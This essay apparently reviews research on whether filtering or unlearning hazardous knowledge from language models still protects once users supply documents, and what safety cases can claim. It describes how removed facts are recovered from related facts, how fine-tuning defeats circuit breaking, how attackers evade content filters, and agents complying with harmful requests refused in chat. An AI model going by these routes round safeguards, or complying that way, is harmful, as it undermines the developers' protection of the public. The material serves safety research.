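Other work also treats willingness separately from knowledge. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) examines why agents may comply with harmful requests that the same models refuse in a chat. It uses a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and measures how strongly each prompt activates it. This measures the model's tendency to refuse, whether or not it could have answered correctly. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that safety got worse in science agents whether they scored higher or lower than the underlying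 model on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

Chen and colleagues' experiments mostly avoid this complication, because models don't normally refuse to discuss Harry Potter or Stephen King. The exception is rejection tuning, which trained the model to reply that it did not know the answer. With tools, that model's score rose from 42.9 to 67.5, which may be partly because it refused less often. On plain questions, which most resemble its training questions, the score rose only from 35.9 to 41.7.

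When a model searches for information on a hazardous subject, the results could both supply the missing facts and make it less likely to refuse. A test that counts only harmful answers would combine the two effects. To separate them, a researcher could first give the model an irrelevant document, since any fall in refusals would then reflect only a greater willingness to answer. To measure knowledge, the researcher could disable refusals in a copy of the model, as Yu and colleagues did for four of their models, and compare how many questions it answered correctly with and without the relevant document.

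## Can a model reason with supplied documents in a field it was never taught?

Most of the tests so far asked for one fact stated in the prompt or the database, but someone who uploads a folder of papers often wants more. Suppose a developer has filtered everything about cheesemaking out of a model's training data, and a user uploads several documents on the subject and asks for a complete plan for making a sheep's-milk cheese at home.

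### Three demands

The easiest part of using supplied documents is finding an answer that one of them states. If a document says to add the rennet (the enzyme that sets milk) at 32°C, the model only has to find that sentence. The open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues mostly measured this ability.

Other parts of the plan require combining several documents. One gives the dose of rennet for cow's milk, another says that sheep's milk needs a fifth less, and the label on the user's bottle says "double strength". No document states the right dose, so the model has to identify all three as relevant before it can calculate it.

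The model also has to fill in what the documents leave out. They were written for people who already make cheese, so they don't describe what curd looks like when it is ready to cut or include the fact that long-life milk hardly sets. If the user reports that the milk is still liquid after an hour, the model has to work out the cause because it isn't in the documents.

Integration means combining supplied material, applying it and filling its gaps, rather than just finding an answer stated in it. A model could be good at finding stated answers but bad at integration, so a high open-book score is weak evidence that it could produce a working plan.

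### What removal should spare and what it may take

Filtering out one subject should not impair a model's reading or general reasoning, because the model learns both from text on every subject. The evidence so far supports this. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did about as well as their unfiltered one on general tests. Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine and saw no noticeable loss on exam questions in biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

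The model may lack the field's vocabulary, its background concepts, and a sense of what is plausible or when something has gone wrong. When Rathi and Radford asked their token-filtered models common health questions, the answers were less correct than the unfiltered model's and about four times less coherent and relevant. The filtered models had apparently lost both medical facts and some of their ability to talk sensibly about medicine. But they had no documents to work from, and a good document might have restored part of that ability.

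How much vocabulary a model retains may depend on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford point out that a model trained with loss masking, which still reads the medical words, may form a useful internal representation of them. It might therefore understand a supplied medical paper better than a model trained with removal, which never sees those words.

Vocabulary is probably the easiest of these losses to repair, since a user can add a glossary. Background concepts may take a textbook. The ability to tell what has gone wrong is harder to supply, because people usually learn it from many failed attempts, which few of them write down. The model also keeps whatever it learned about neighbouring subjects that the filter didn't remove. A model that has read about yoghurt, enzymes and the effects of heat on proteins might guess why long-life milk doesn't set.

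### Why a lookup score is not enough

Suppose the plan for the cheese has 12 steps. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) The documents cover nine steps, and both a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one get each of these right 95% of the time. On the three steps that the documents don't cover, the filtered model succeeds 30% of the time and the unfiltered model 70%. If success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another, the chances of completing the whole plan are

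filtered: 0.95⁹ × 0.3³ ≈ 1.7%

unfiltered: 0.95⁹ × 0.7³ ≈ 21.6%

In this example, filtering makes a complete plan nearly 13 times less likely even when the user has documents. An open-book test about the covered steps would miss this effect because both models would score 95%, and a developer with only that result might conclude that filtering achieves nothing once the user has documents.

The size of that advantage depends heavily on assuming that the steps are independent. The three gaps might all depend on one missing idea, such as how heat affects milk proteins, so that a model gets either all three right or none. A user might also notice when a step fails and ask the model to try again. The table uses the same invented figures to show the results in these cases, and when the user finds documents for every step.

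| Assumption | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent, one attempt each | 1.7% | 21.6% |
| The three uncovered steps succeed or fail together | 18.9% | 44.1% |
| Up to three independent attempts at each uncovered step | 17.9% | 58.1% |
| Documents cover all 12 steps | 54.0% | 54.0% |

Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell that a step has failed. Anyone can see the failure when milk stays liquid instead of setting. But if a cheese looks fine for two months and then tastes bitter, its maker has much less evidence of what went wrong, and the filtered model may not be able to identify which of the 12 steps to suspect.

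The 30% is also a guess about how much the model can work out from neighbouring subjects. If it succeeded 60% of the time on the steps the documents don't cover, it would complete 13.6% of plans in the independent case, and most of the advantage from filtering would disappear. Experiments are needed to show whether real models are closer to 30% or 60%, and the most relevant existing ones each test only part of that question.

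### Inferring an erased fact from related ones

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could work out an erased fact from related facts the model had kept, a weakness that deep unlearning tries to remove. They call the dependence between such facts "knowledge correlation".

They took 200 facts that each of two models knew, such as that a firm called B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, and applied five unlearning methods. They then asked the unlearned model about related facts, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers. A related fact counted as retained if the model chose "Yes" and the uncertainty of its answer was at most 1 bit, where uncertainty is

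H = −Σ p · log₂ p

and the sum runs over the probabilities p of the three answers. An even split between "Yes" and one other answer gives exactly 1 bit. The search followed chains of up to three links from the subject of the erased fact.

A stronger model, o4-mini, received the retained facts and rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the erased one. The researchers measured how much unlearning lowered this rating and compared that with the drop in a test of the erased fact alone. Unlearning appeared at least 20% less effective in most settings when the test included related facts, and over 30% less effective in more than half. In one setting on Qwen2.5-7B, NPO lowered the rating by 39% when the test covered only the erased fact, but by only 24% when it included related facts.

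In the Toronto case, the model's uncertainty about who created the building rose from 0.25 to 1.13 bits, so the fact seemed to be gone. But the model still affirmed that B+H Architects was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owned Brookfield Place. From these two facts, o4-mini could infer who created the building.

That inference is more a good guess than a deduction, since a company can own buildings that its best-known architects didn't design. To make it, o4-mini has to know how architects and property companies usually deal with each other. Wei and colleagues told the model to use only the supplied facts, and they found no outside facts in its answers for the 50 cases they read. But o4-mini could hardly have set aside its general idea of what an architect does, and a model whose knowledge of a field has been removed might lack the corresponding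 idea in that field.

Unlearning that also removed the related facts tended to damage much of the model's other knowledge. One method lowered the rating on Llama 3 8B by 90% and left under 1% of the supporting facts. However, the model gave the same answers as before to only 17.5% of questions about neighbouring facts.

Filtering out a whole field would also remove most of the related facts, which would largely prevent someone who only questions the model from recovering an erased fact through them. Supplying papers that contain those related facts would make this possible again, because an answer can follow from a set of papers even if none of them states it. Wei and colleagues show that a strong model with its background knowledge intact can often make such inferences when the chain of reasoning is short. They didn't supply documents to the unlearned models or ask them to do the reasoning.

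### Learning a language from one book

Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, comes closer to a field that a model was never taught. In Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a benchmark that Tanzer and colleagues published in 2024, models translate between Kalamang and English using material in the prompt. According to *Cartridges* (2025), that material is a grammar textbook, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. Models translated far better with it than without it, and Tanzer and colleagues suggested that the models were using the grammar.

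Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. They separated the book's translated examples from its grammatical explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores below, out of 100, measure how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a correct one.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
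|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations were more than four times as long as the examples but helped less. The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translation into Kalamang, but most of that difference disappeared when the researchers added word-by-word analyses to the example sentences, raising their score to 33.7. Aycock and colleagues concluded that nearly all the improvement came from the examples, and they found no evidence that models use grammatical explanations effectively for translation.

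Giving the model only the explanations roughly doubled its score, which counts somewhat against that conclusion. Perhaps the model picked up Kalamang words quoted in the explanations, since a plain word list did at least as well.

In a different test, the model had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from one with its words rearranged. A compact list of the language's grammatical features improved accuracy by up to 3% over the book's translated examples and 8% over the whole book. This suggests the model could use abstract rules when they were presented compactly and were relevant to the task.

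Results from other languages are mixed. *Back to School* (2024) reports that adding a grammar book to the other material raised the translation score for Chuvash from 22.9 to 26.6 but lowered it for Chokwe from 28.1 to 26.5.

If the finding about examples applies to other fields, ten complete recipes with notes on how each cheese turned out might help our filtered model more than a chapter on the chemistry of milk. This is a tentative extrapolation from a 2024 model and a single kind of task, translation. Small errors also matter less in translation than in a 12-step plan, because a sentence with two wrong words still gets most of the points.

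Gemini lacked knowledge of Kalamang, but its training data covered grammar, including terms such as "object marker", and a great many other languages. The equivalent for cheese would be a model trained on every cheese except one. A developer who removes a whole field also removes the related cases, so MTOB probably overstates how much documents could help a filtered model.

### Tasks that depend on new knowledge

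CL-bench comes closest to testing integration, and the best model tested solved 23.7% of its tasks. Dou and colleagues used invented material, obscure material, and real material that experts had altered, such as scientific definitions. Each task has about 17 yes-or-no requirements on average, and a model must meet all of them to solve it. About half the tasks also depend on the solutions to earlier ones.

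Models did best when the material resembled a reference manual. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required applying explicit regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Models did much worse on legal advice tasks, which require weighing evidence and reaching a judgment, and one model's score was more than 25 percentage points lower. On average, models solved only 11.8% of the tasks that required finding patterns in data or reasoning inside a simulated environment.

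One task supplied the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusty wind and demanded a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro found individual facts in the manual but did not put together a complete procedure. It correctly noticed that the manual contained no command for skipping the checks, but its plan left out the mandatory airspace request, which the manual described, and did not specify which drone to send or where.

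*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* reports that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.6% of the tasks in that set-up. In 281 tasks it missed exactly one requirement, and three-quarters of those misses concerned a local rule, such as a prescribed label or order, rather than a fact. For example, an answer fails if it finds the anomaly in a stream of events but omits the exact warning code from the manual. Such mistakes would often be harmless to someone making cheese, so the share of tasks solved may understate how much a model can help.

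Those two percentages also suggest that GPT-5.1's errors were not independent. If it had met each requirement independently 76% of the time, it would have solved a task with 17 requirements only about 1% of the time. It did far better, presumably because its errors clustered in the harder tasks. If errors on the cheese plan clustered in the same way, the 13-fold advantage calculated by assuming independence would overstate the effect of filtering.

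The same work raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1%, reported in July 2026 as the best result to date. The software has the model list the requirements it can find in the context, draft an answer, check the draft against the list and repair it. The same method raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 16.1% to 22.3%. Some of the weakness therefore comes from how people use a model, and an attacker or an ordinary customer could use similar software. Newer versions don't always score higher. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1% in the original tests, lower than GPT-5.1.

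Models struggle to combine records even when the subject is familiar. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a separate benchmark of 405 tasks, uses material such as group chats, training logs and cycling notes. In one task, the model must work out the final date, place and attendance of a book club's dinner from a long group chat. The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. No one had filtered these everyday subjects out of the models' training data. If a filtered model failed a task with many documents, that would therefore be weak evidence that filtering caused the failure, unless an unfiltered model succeeded on the same task.

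The models tested on CL-bench also had the background knowledge that filtering would remove. A model that reads the laws of an invented country has already learned from real law what a precedent is and how courts weigh evidence. If law were filtered out of its training data, it would have to learn those ideas from the same documents.

Experts put everything a model needs into the CL-bench context, so the benchmark doesn't measure gap-filling. Between 0.3% and 3.3% of failures were refusals, typically on the grounds that the model lacked enough information. Those grounds are always wrong on CL-bench but would sometimes be right with the cheese documents. There, a model that could detect when information was missing would be more useful to the user than one that guessed.

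### An experiment with filtered and unfiltered twins

A direct test would give the same documents and tasks to two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, and make the tasks harder in stages. O'Brien and colleagues released such models partly so that other researchers could study the effects of removing a subset of training data. Rathi and Radford's models, trained with medical content filtered out, would also work, and researchers could publish the medical tasks in full.

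Both sets of models are small, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't train theirs to follow instructions. A researcher would have to train both twins on the same instruction data, screened with the original filter to keep the missing subject out. The twins might still fail nearly every hard task, since even much larger models solve few CL-bench tasks. Larger twins would be better, but they would be expensive because each pair requires two full training runs.

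*CLBench-V* (2026), which uses pages, charts and maps as context, provides a pattern for grading the tasks. It separates finding evidence in the context from applying new information, and both from learning new knowledge. For the question here, the levels could be:

- no documents, to confirm that the unfiltered twin knows the subject and the filtered one doesn't
- one document that states the answer
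- several documents that together determine the answer
- a procedure of 12 steps with documents for every step
- the same procedure after the researcher deletes the passages for one, three or six steps
- a report that the procedure has gone wrong, with a request to find the cause

Experts in the subject would have to check that the deleted information is missing and that the remaining documents don't imply it. The researcher would supply the documents directly, because with a search tool it would be hard to tell whether a model had failed to find the papers or failed to understand them. The twin models would also do similar tasks in a subject that the filter didn't remove, such as car repair. If their results differed there too, the filter would have damaged more than the model's knowledge of the target subject.

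Scoring only finished procedures would be misleading. With the cheese example's success rates and independent steps, the gap between the twins is 23 percentage points when one step lacks a document, 20 when three do and 9 when six do. The gap shrinks because the unfiltered model also starts to fail, even though its advantage on each step without a document stays the same. The researcher should therefore score each step and separate formatting errors from errors about the subject.

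If the filtered model matched its unfiltered twin until passages were missing and then did worse, removal would be giving protection that an open-book test can't detect. If it did equally well even with passages missing, general reasoning and knowledge of neighbouring subjects would be enough to fill the gaps. It might also do worse as soon as a task required several documents, even complete ones, which would suggest that it couldn't follow the field's vocabulary or concepts.

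One more condition would show how durable any protection is. The researcher could repeat the tasks that have missing passages with a glossary and an introductory textbook added to the prompt, after checking that neither states the missing steps. If the filtered twin caught up with the unfiltered one, a user could overcome the filter by supplying introductory texts. If it stayed behind, the user would have to supply what the textbook doesn't teach, from their own experience or someone else's, and trials of human novices would become relevant.

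## What can a safety case still claim from removed knowledge?

A developer who filters a subject out of a model's training data usually hopes to claim that the model is safe to release, or at least safer. Engineers in other industries normally present such a claim and its evidence in a safety case, a format that several researchers have adapted to language models. A safety case based on removed knowledge includes a premise that supplied documents make false.

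### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. Engineers begin a safety case when they start developing a system and revise it until they retire the system.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, cite a classification by Clymer and others of the arguments an AI safety case can use. An inability argument is that the system cannot do the harmful task at all, even without safeguards. A control argument is that the system can't do it with the safeguards in place. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could do it but consistently won't. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people have reason to trust.

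Developers who remove knowledge from a model are trying to make an inability argument true. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that inability arguments are the simplest and best understood kind, and that developers largely relied on them, whether or not they said so.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched an inability argument for a system that many people use for open-ended purposes. The argument's main claim is that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. To support this claim, the developer lists dangerous capabilities and gives evidence that the system lacks each one. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that such a case would be sufficient, even for systems of the near future.

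Goemans and colleagues give a more detailed example for cyberattacks. The developer first describes the easiest ways the model could cause harm, naming an attacker, a method and a target for each. One attacker is a technically minded person with no security training. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, such as puzzles that require breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string. The pass mark depends on how well people at different skill levels do with only an internet search. If the model doesn't raise the untrained person's performance to that of an apprentice in computer security, the developer can claim that this route to harm poses no unacceptable risk.

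The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim. For example, a company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose tasks the model performs badly on.

### The argument from removed knowledge

For a model whose developer has removed a hazardous subject, an inability argument could have these premises:

1. The model scores close to chance on closed-book tests of the subject.
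2. The testers tried hard enough to bring out whatever the model can do.
3. The model that they tested matches the system that people will use.

The conclusion is that people can't get hazardous help on the subject from the system. The argument also depends on the test questions being a good proxy for hazardous ability, which is uncertain for any multiple-choice test.

Filtering can make the premise about closed-book scores true. The strongest filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried lowered the score on their harder test to chance. Hints and further training recovered relatively little, which supports the premise about the testers' effort. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that it really lacks an ability.

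The premise that the tested model matches the deployed system fails if users can supply documents. A closed-book test measures the model's answers without any supplied text. Users of the deployed system may supply a paper on the missing subject, and filtered models given a relevant abstract did almost as well as an unfiltered one.

A safety case that relies on testing a model without documents has a basic flaw. The definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A test without documents is evidence about an environment that most users won't be in. Even if the test conditions match the operating environment at release, that can change later. If a company adds file uploads to a chat product, the weights and the closed-book score stay the same, but the company has to revise its safety case.

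Supplied documents also cast doubt on the premise about the testers' effort. Goemans and colleagues say that the most thorough testing typically includes fine-tuning the model and giving it tools such as a web browser. They accept less effort when the attackers are unsophisticated, but even those attackers can paste a page into a chat window, so a tester who never tries this hasn't done enough for any kind of attacker.

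### A claim about the model alone

The developer could repair the safety case by claiming only that the model can't state the hazardous knowledge when its prompt contains nothing relevant.

This narrower claim is still useful. A user who gets past the model's refusals but has no documents will learn little about the removed subject, and someone who steals the weights will have to find material to train the model on or put in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues think resistance to tampering could help developers make inability arguments for models whose weights are private.

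But the claim holds only if no text containing the removed knowledge reaches the model, and few companies can guarantee that. Even if a company turns off web search and file uploads, users can paste text into the chat box. A museum guide app that only lets visitors choose questions from a menu could meet the condition, but a general-purpose assistant can't. The assistant's developer could therefore use the claim as one part of a safety case but not as its conclusion.

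The claim is also limited to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. After safety training, the filtered models sometimes resisted certain adversarial prompts less than unfiltered models did. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge. A developer therefore can't cite missing knowledge as evidence that a model will behave well.

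### A test with the documents included

A developer could instead supply documents or a search tool during the test, so that the test matches the product. A filtered model would then probably fail, because it would find the answers stated in the documents. The developer would have to change the model or the claim.

The developer could add circuit breaking, which stopped filtered models from using supplied abstracts. But circuit breaking is a safeguard, so the inability argument would become a control argument. The developer would need evidence that attackers can't defeat the safeguard, and fine-tuning defeated it in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

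The developer could also concede that the model can look things up but argue that it can't do the harder task of producing a working plan. Supporting this claim would require tests of whether the model can combine pieces of information, rather than just find them.

Whichever claim they test, testers have to guess which documents users will supply. Goemans and colleagues raise a similar problem with fine-tuning data. A state might have a private collection of software vulnerabilities that the evaluators can't obtain, so a model fine-tuned on it could do better than the model did in the test. They suggest setting the pass mark cautiously, so that a model that performs somewhat better in real use would still be safe. A cautious pass mark on a closed-book test would probably not allow for the improvement from supplied documents, given how much a single abstract helped the filtered models.

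The defeater about commercial pressure applies here too. A filtered model looks safest on a closed-book test, so a company has a reason to report that test and leave out the open-book one. Goemans and colleagues recommend that outsiders review the choice of tasks, and these reviewers could start by asking for both scores.

### Documents that are hard to obtain

A developer might accept that the model can use documents but argue that few attackers could get the right ones. This argument can be sound for some material. If neither a user nor a search tool can find a text, the model has to rely on its weights, so whatever protection removal gave remains.

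A safety case can argue more strongly that the needed documents are hard to obtain when the attacker fine-tunes the model than when the attacker only writes a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that assembling good fine-tuning data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help, and it could be harder still for truly hazardous material. But an attacker who writes a prompt may need only one paper, or the few that cover a particular step, and the estimate doesn't show that those would be expensive to get.

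Controlled access, in which a repository gives sensitive data only to people it has approved, could make some documents harder to get. AI researchers already do this on a small scale. Users must register before they can download the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the documents that their filter had removed, because these would have been a ready-made collection of texts on the filtered subject.

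Both examples control access to a collection, but not to the information in it. Many of the papers and web pages are presumably still available elsewhere. Controlled access makes them slower to find, which may be enough to stop a casual user. It could protect new data much better, such as unpublished measurements from a virology laboratory, if the laboratory restricts access before anyone makes a public copy.

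Such a scheme would also leave developers with less to filter out, because data that never appears on the open web doesn't enter training sets collected from it. But a leak can make both protections fail. Users can paste the leaked data into prompts, and the next model may learn it in training unless a filter catches it.

A developer whose safety case relies on documents being scarce therefore has to keep checking that they still are. For cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues want developers to monitor new threats after release, with a written procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. A company could similarly monitor documents by testing each month whether its search tool can find them, but these tests wouldn't detect documents that people exchange privately. Where access to data is controlled, the checks that slow attackers also slow researchers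 who need the data for vaccines or treatments.

### What the model adds to the documents

In the last repair, the developer accepts that a user has the documents and that the model can read them, but argues that the model adds little because the user could read them too. O'Brien and colleagues write in a footnote to their open-book experiment that when an attack depends on a search tool, the model is likely to offer limited extra help because a person could use the same tool directly.

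This argument is strong for simple lookup. Anyone who has an abstract saying that heather honey turns runny when stirred can read that sentence themselves. A model that repeats it saves them perhaps a minute, so blocking the model would prevent very little.

But besides repeating a sentence, a model can suggest search terms that a novice wouldn't know, pick three useful papers from a thousand, explain technical language and combine instructions from different sources. How much a model helps with such work depends on how well it integrates information, and the evidence on that ability is mixed.

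The developer's claim is about a difference between two probabilities:

help from the model = P(success with documents and model) − P(success with documents alone)

The contribution of removal is a separate difference:

harm prevented by removal = P(success with documents and unfiltered model) − P(success with documents and filtered model)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people with the cheese documents succeed without a model, 12% succeed with a filtered model and 25% with an unfiltered one. The filtered model adds only 2 percentage points, and filtering has prevented a further 13. If only 13% succeed with the unfiltered model, the filtered model still adds 2 points, but filtering has prevented only 1. The product may be acceptably safe in this second case, but filtering contributes little to its safety. A developer who argues that models add little to documents therefore risks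 implying that removing the knowledge was unnecessary.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct evidence on how much a model adds comes from a randomized trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with language models blocked.

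The participants worked in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks, which together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no protocols, so they had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

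Few people in either group achieved the main outcome, which was completing the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, participants who completed the study | 79.7% | 62.5% |

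The first row compares four people with five, so the internet group's small advantage isn't meaningful. The result in the second row narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among people who completed the study (P = 0.025), but dropping out isn't random, so this comparison is less reliable. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.

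Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest disadvantage to more than a doubling. When the researchers divided the tasks into smaller steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of the 22 steps.

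The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials. A novice may not recognise such mistakes or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put in writing. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the group with models never uploaded an image, although those who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

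These results lend some support to the argument that a model adds little to what a user can already find. Hong and colleagues compared the models with the open internet, which is close to the comparison the argument requires, and they had switched off the models' safety classifiers. They did not remove knowledge from the models, although the companies may have filtered some of the training data. Filtering more knowledge out of the same models would probably not have made them more helpful to a novice.

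The support is weaker than the headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. Paid students who could use the models only during sessions may not behave like a determined attacker.

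The trial also used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, and newer models may make fewer mistakes and be easier to use. A developer releasing a model now couldn't rely on this trial alone. The trial doesn't show what filtering achieves either, because no group used a filtered model.

### Hosted models and open weights

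The value of each repair depends on who runs the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can screen users' prompts and uploaded files, decide what the search tool may return, check the answers, and withdraw the model if its safety case turns out to be wrong.

For a hosted product, then, removal can be one layer in a control argument. Suppose a content filter misses a share m of hazardous requests, and a share d of the missed requests come with the necessary document, whether the user or the search tool supplied it. If the user needs only a fact that the document states, then roughly

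share answered without removal = m

share answered with ideal removal = m × d

If m is 2% and d is 30%, both invented values, removal reduces the share of hazardous requests that get an answer from 2% to 0.6%. People who can find the right paper may also be better at evading filters, which would make d larger and the benefit smaller. The provider can lower d by keeping hazardous sites out of its search tool, but it can't control what users already have on their own computers.

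A second layer is useful because monitoring sometimes fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. It later checked the messages with a model that flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. Even with the filters off, a model that had never learned the hazardous material could have given little of it to a contractor who brought no documents.

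With open weights, the developer loses all these controls on release. In their work on agents, Chen, Liu and colleagues assume that the developer can train the model before release, but that an attacker then chooses the prompts, software and tools. According to a blog post about the filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, suppressing knowledge after training is a plausible safeguard only when users must go through an interface that the developer monitors.

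Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take an open model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. Its safety case therefore has to account for future tools as well as current ones. A developer might test a filtered model with today's search tools and find that the model can't combine the results. Next year, somebody could connect the same weights to better search software, or have a stronger model pick out the relevant passages first. The developer couldn't respond by changing the product, as the provider of a hosted model could.

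Removal is more useful for open weights in one respect, because it continues to hinder attackers who fine-tune the model. But it can't support the claim that the model will be unable to help someone who supplies documents. The developer would have to argue that the documents are scarce or that the model adds little to them, and expect that to remain true for as long as people keep copies of the weights.

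### Knowledge for trusted users

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that hosted providers could make use of filtered models' ability to use documents. A provider could keep dual-use texts, which have both beneficial and harmful uses, in a separate database. The system would search the database and add relevant passages to the prompt only for vetted users, such as vaccine researchers.

This way, one filtered model could serve both approved users and everyone else, and the provider could add a document, withdraw it or end a user's access without retraining. The provider could not use circuit breaking, because it would block approved users too.

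The database protects only what outsiders can't get elsewhere. If it contains published papers, an unapproved user can upload the same papers and get much the same help, unless a content filter catches them. The arrangement therefore works best with controlled data. It also depends on good vetting, because people inside an approved group can be a risk too, as the gap in Anthropic's monitoring of contractors shows.

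A database may also not be enough for trusted researchers, because a filtered model that is given facts might still lack the background to notice a mistake or fill a gap. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative, called GRAM, that keeps this background in a removable part of the model. AE Studio developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic, and the work was a spotlight paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, according to AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*.

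GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the network, grouped into one module for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, it learns in the usual way. When it trains on virology, the general weights stay frozen and only the virology module changes. The developer can later delete that module from the public version and keep it in the version for a vetted laboratory. With four modules that can each be kept or deleted, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

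The researchers tested models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, both at removing the knowledge and at resisting attempts to train it back in. The tests measured how well the models predict text, not how well they do real tasks. Anthropic had not used GRAM in any production model and wasn't sure it ever would.

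A module should help a trusted user with integration more than a database does, because the model has learned the subject. Modules probably have the same weakness as filtering when an untrusted user supplies documents, though the published tests don't include supplied documents.

### What developers claim for filtering

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on what remained. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure it from the 25% that a model would score by guessing:

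1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced the lead over guessing by 42% on their multiple-choice questions. The two teams used different models and questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But Anthropic's filtered model still had two-thirds of the original lead, so even the premise that closed-book scores are close to chance would be false for it.

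Anthropic's researchers also found that a more accurate classifier didn't always make a better filter. A large model that followed written instructions was the most accurate at sorting artificial test documents. But when the researchers added it as a second check on the real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filtering. They suggest that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer who cited only the classifier's accuracy in a safety case would have missed this result.

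Chen, Tucker and colleagues claim that filtering improves safety while preserving useful abilities, not that it makes a model safe. They leave to future work the question of how much of the lost ability an attacker could recover by fine-tuning or by putting material in the prompt, so their results can't support a claim about a product that accepts documents.

OpenAI has made a similar but less detailed statement about gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model card, in which OpenAI says it filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, to improve the model's safety. This is a claim about the training data, and to make one about what people can do with gpt-oss, OpenAI would need tests in which the model could browse the web or read supplied papers, since anyone who downloads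 the weights can add a browser. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the large companies reveal little about their pretraining because of competition and copyright. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, wrote that he hadn't seen much about data filtering from developers of open models either.

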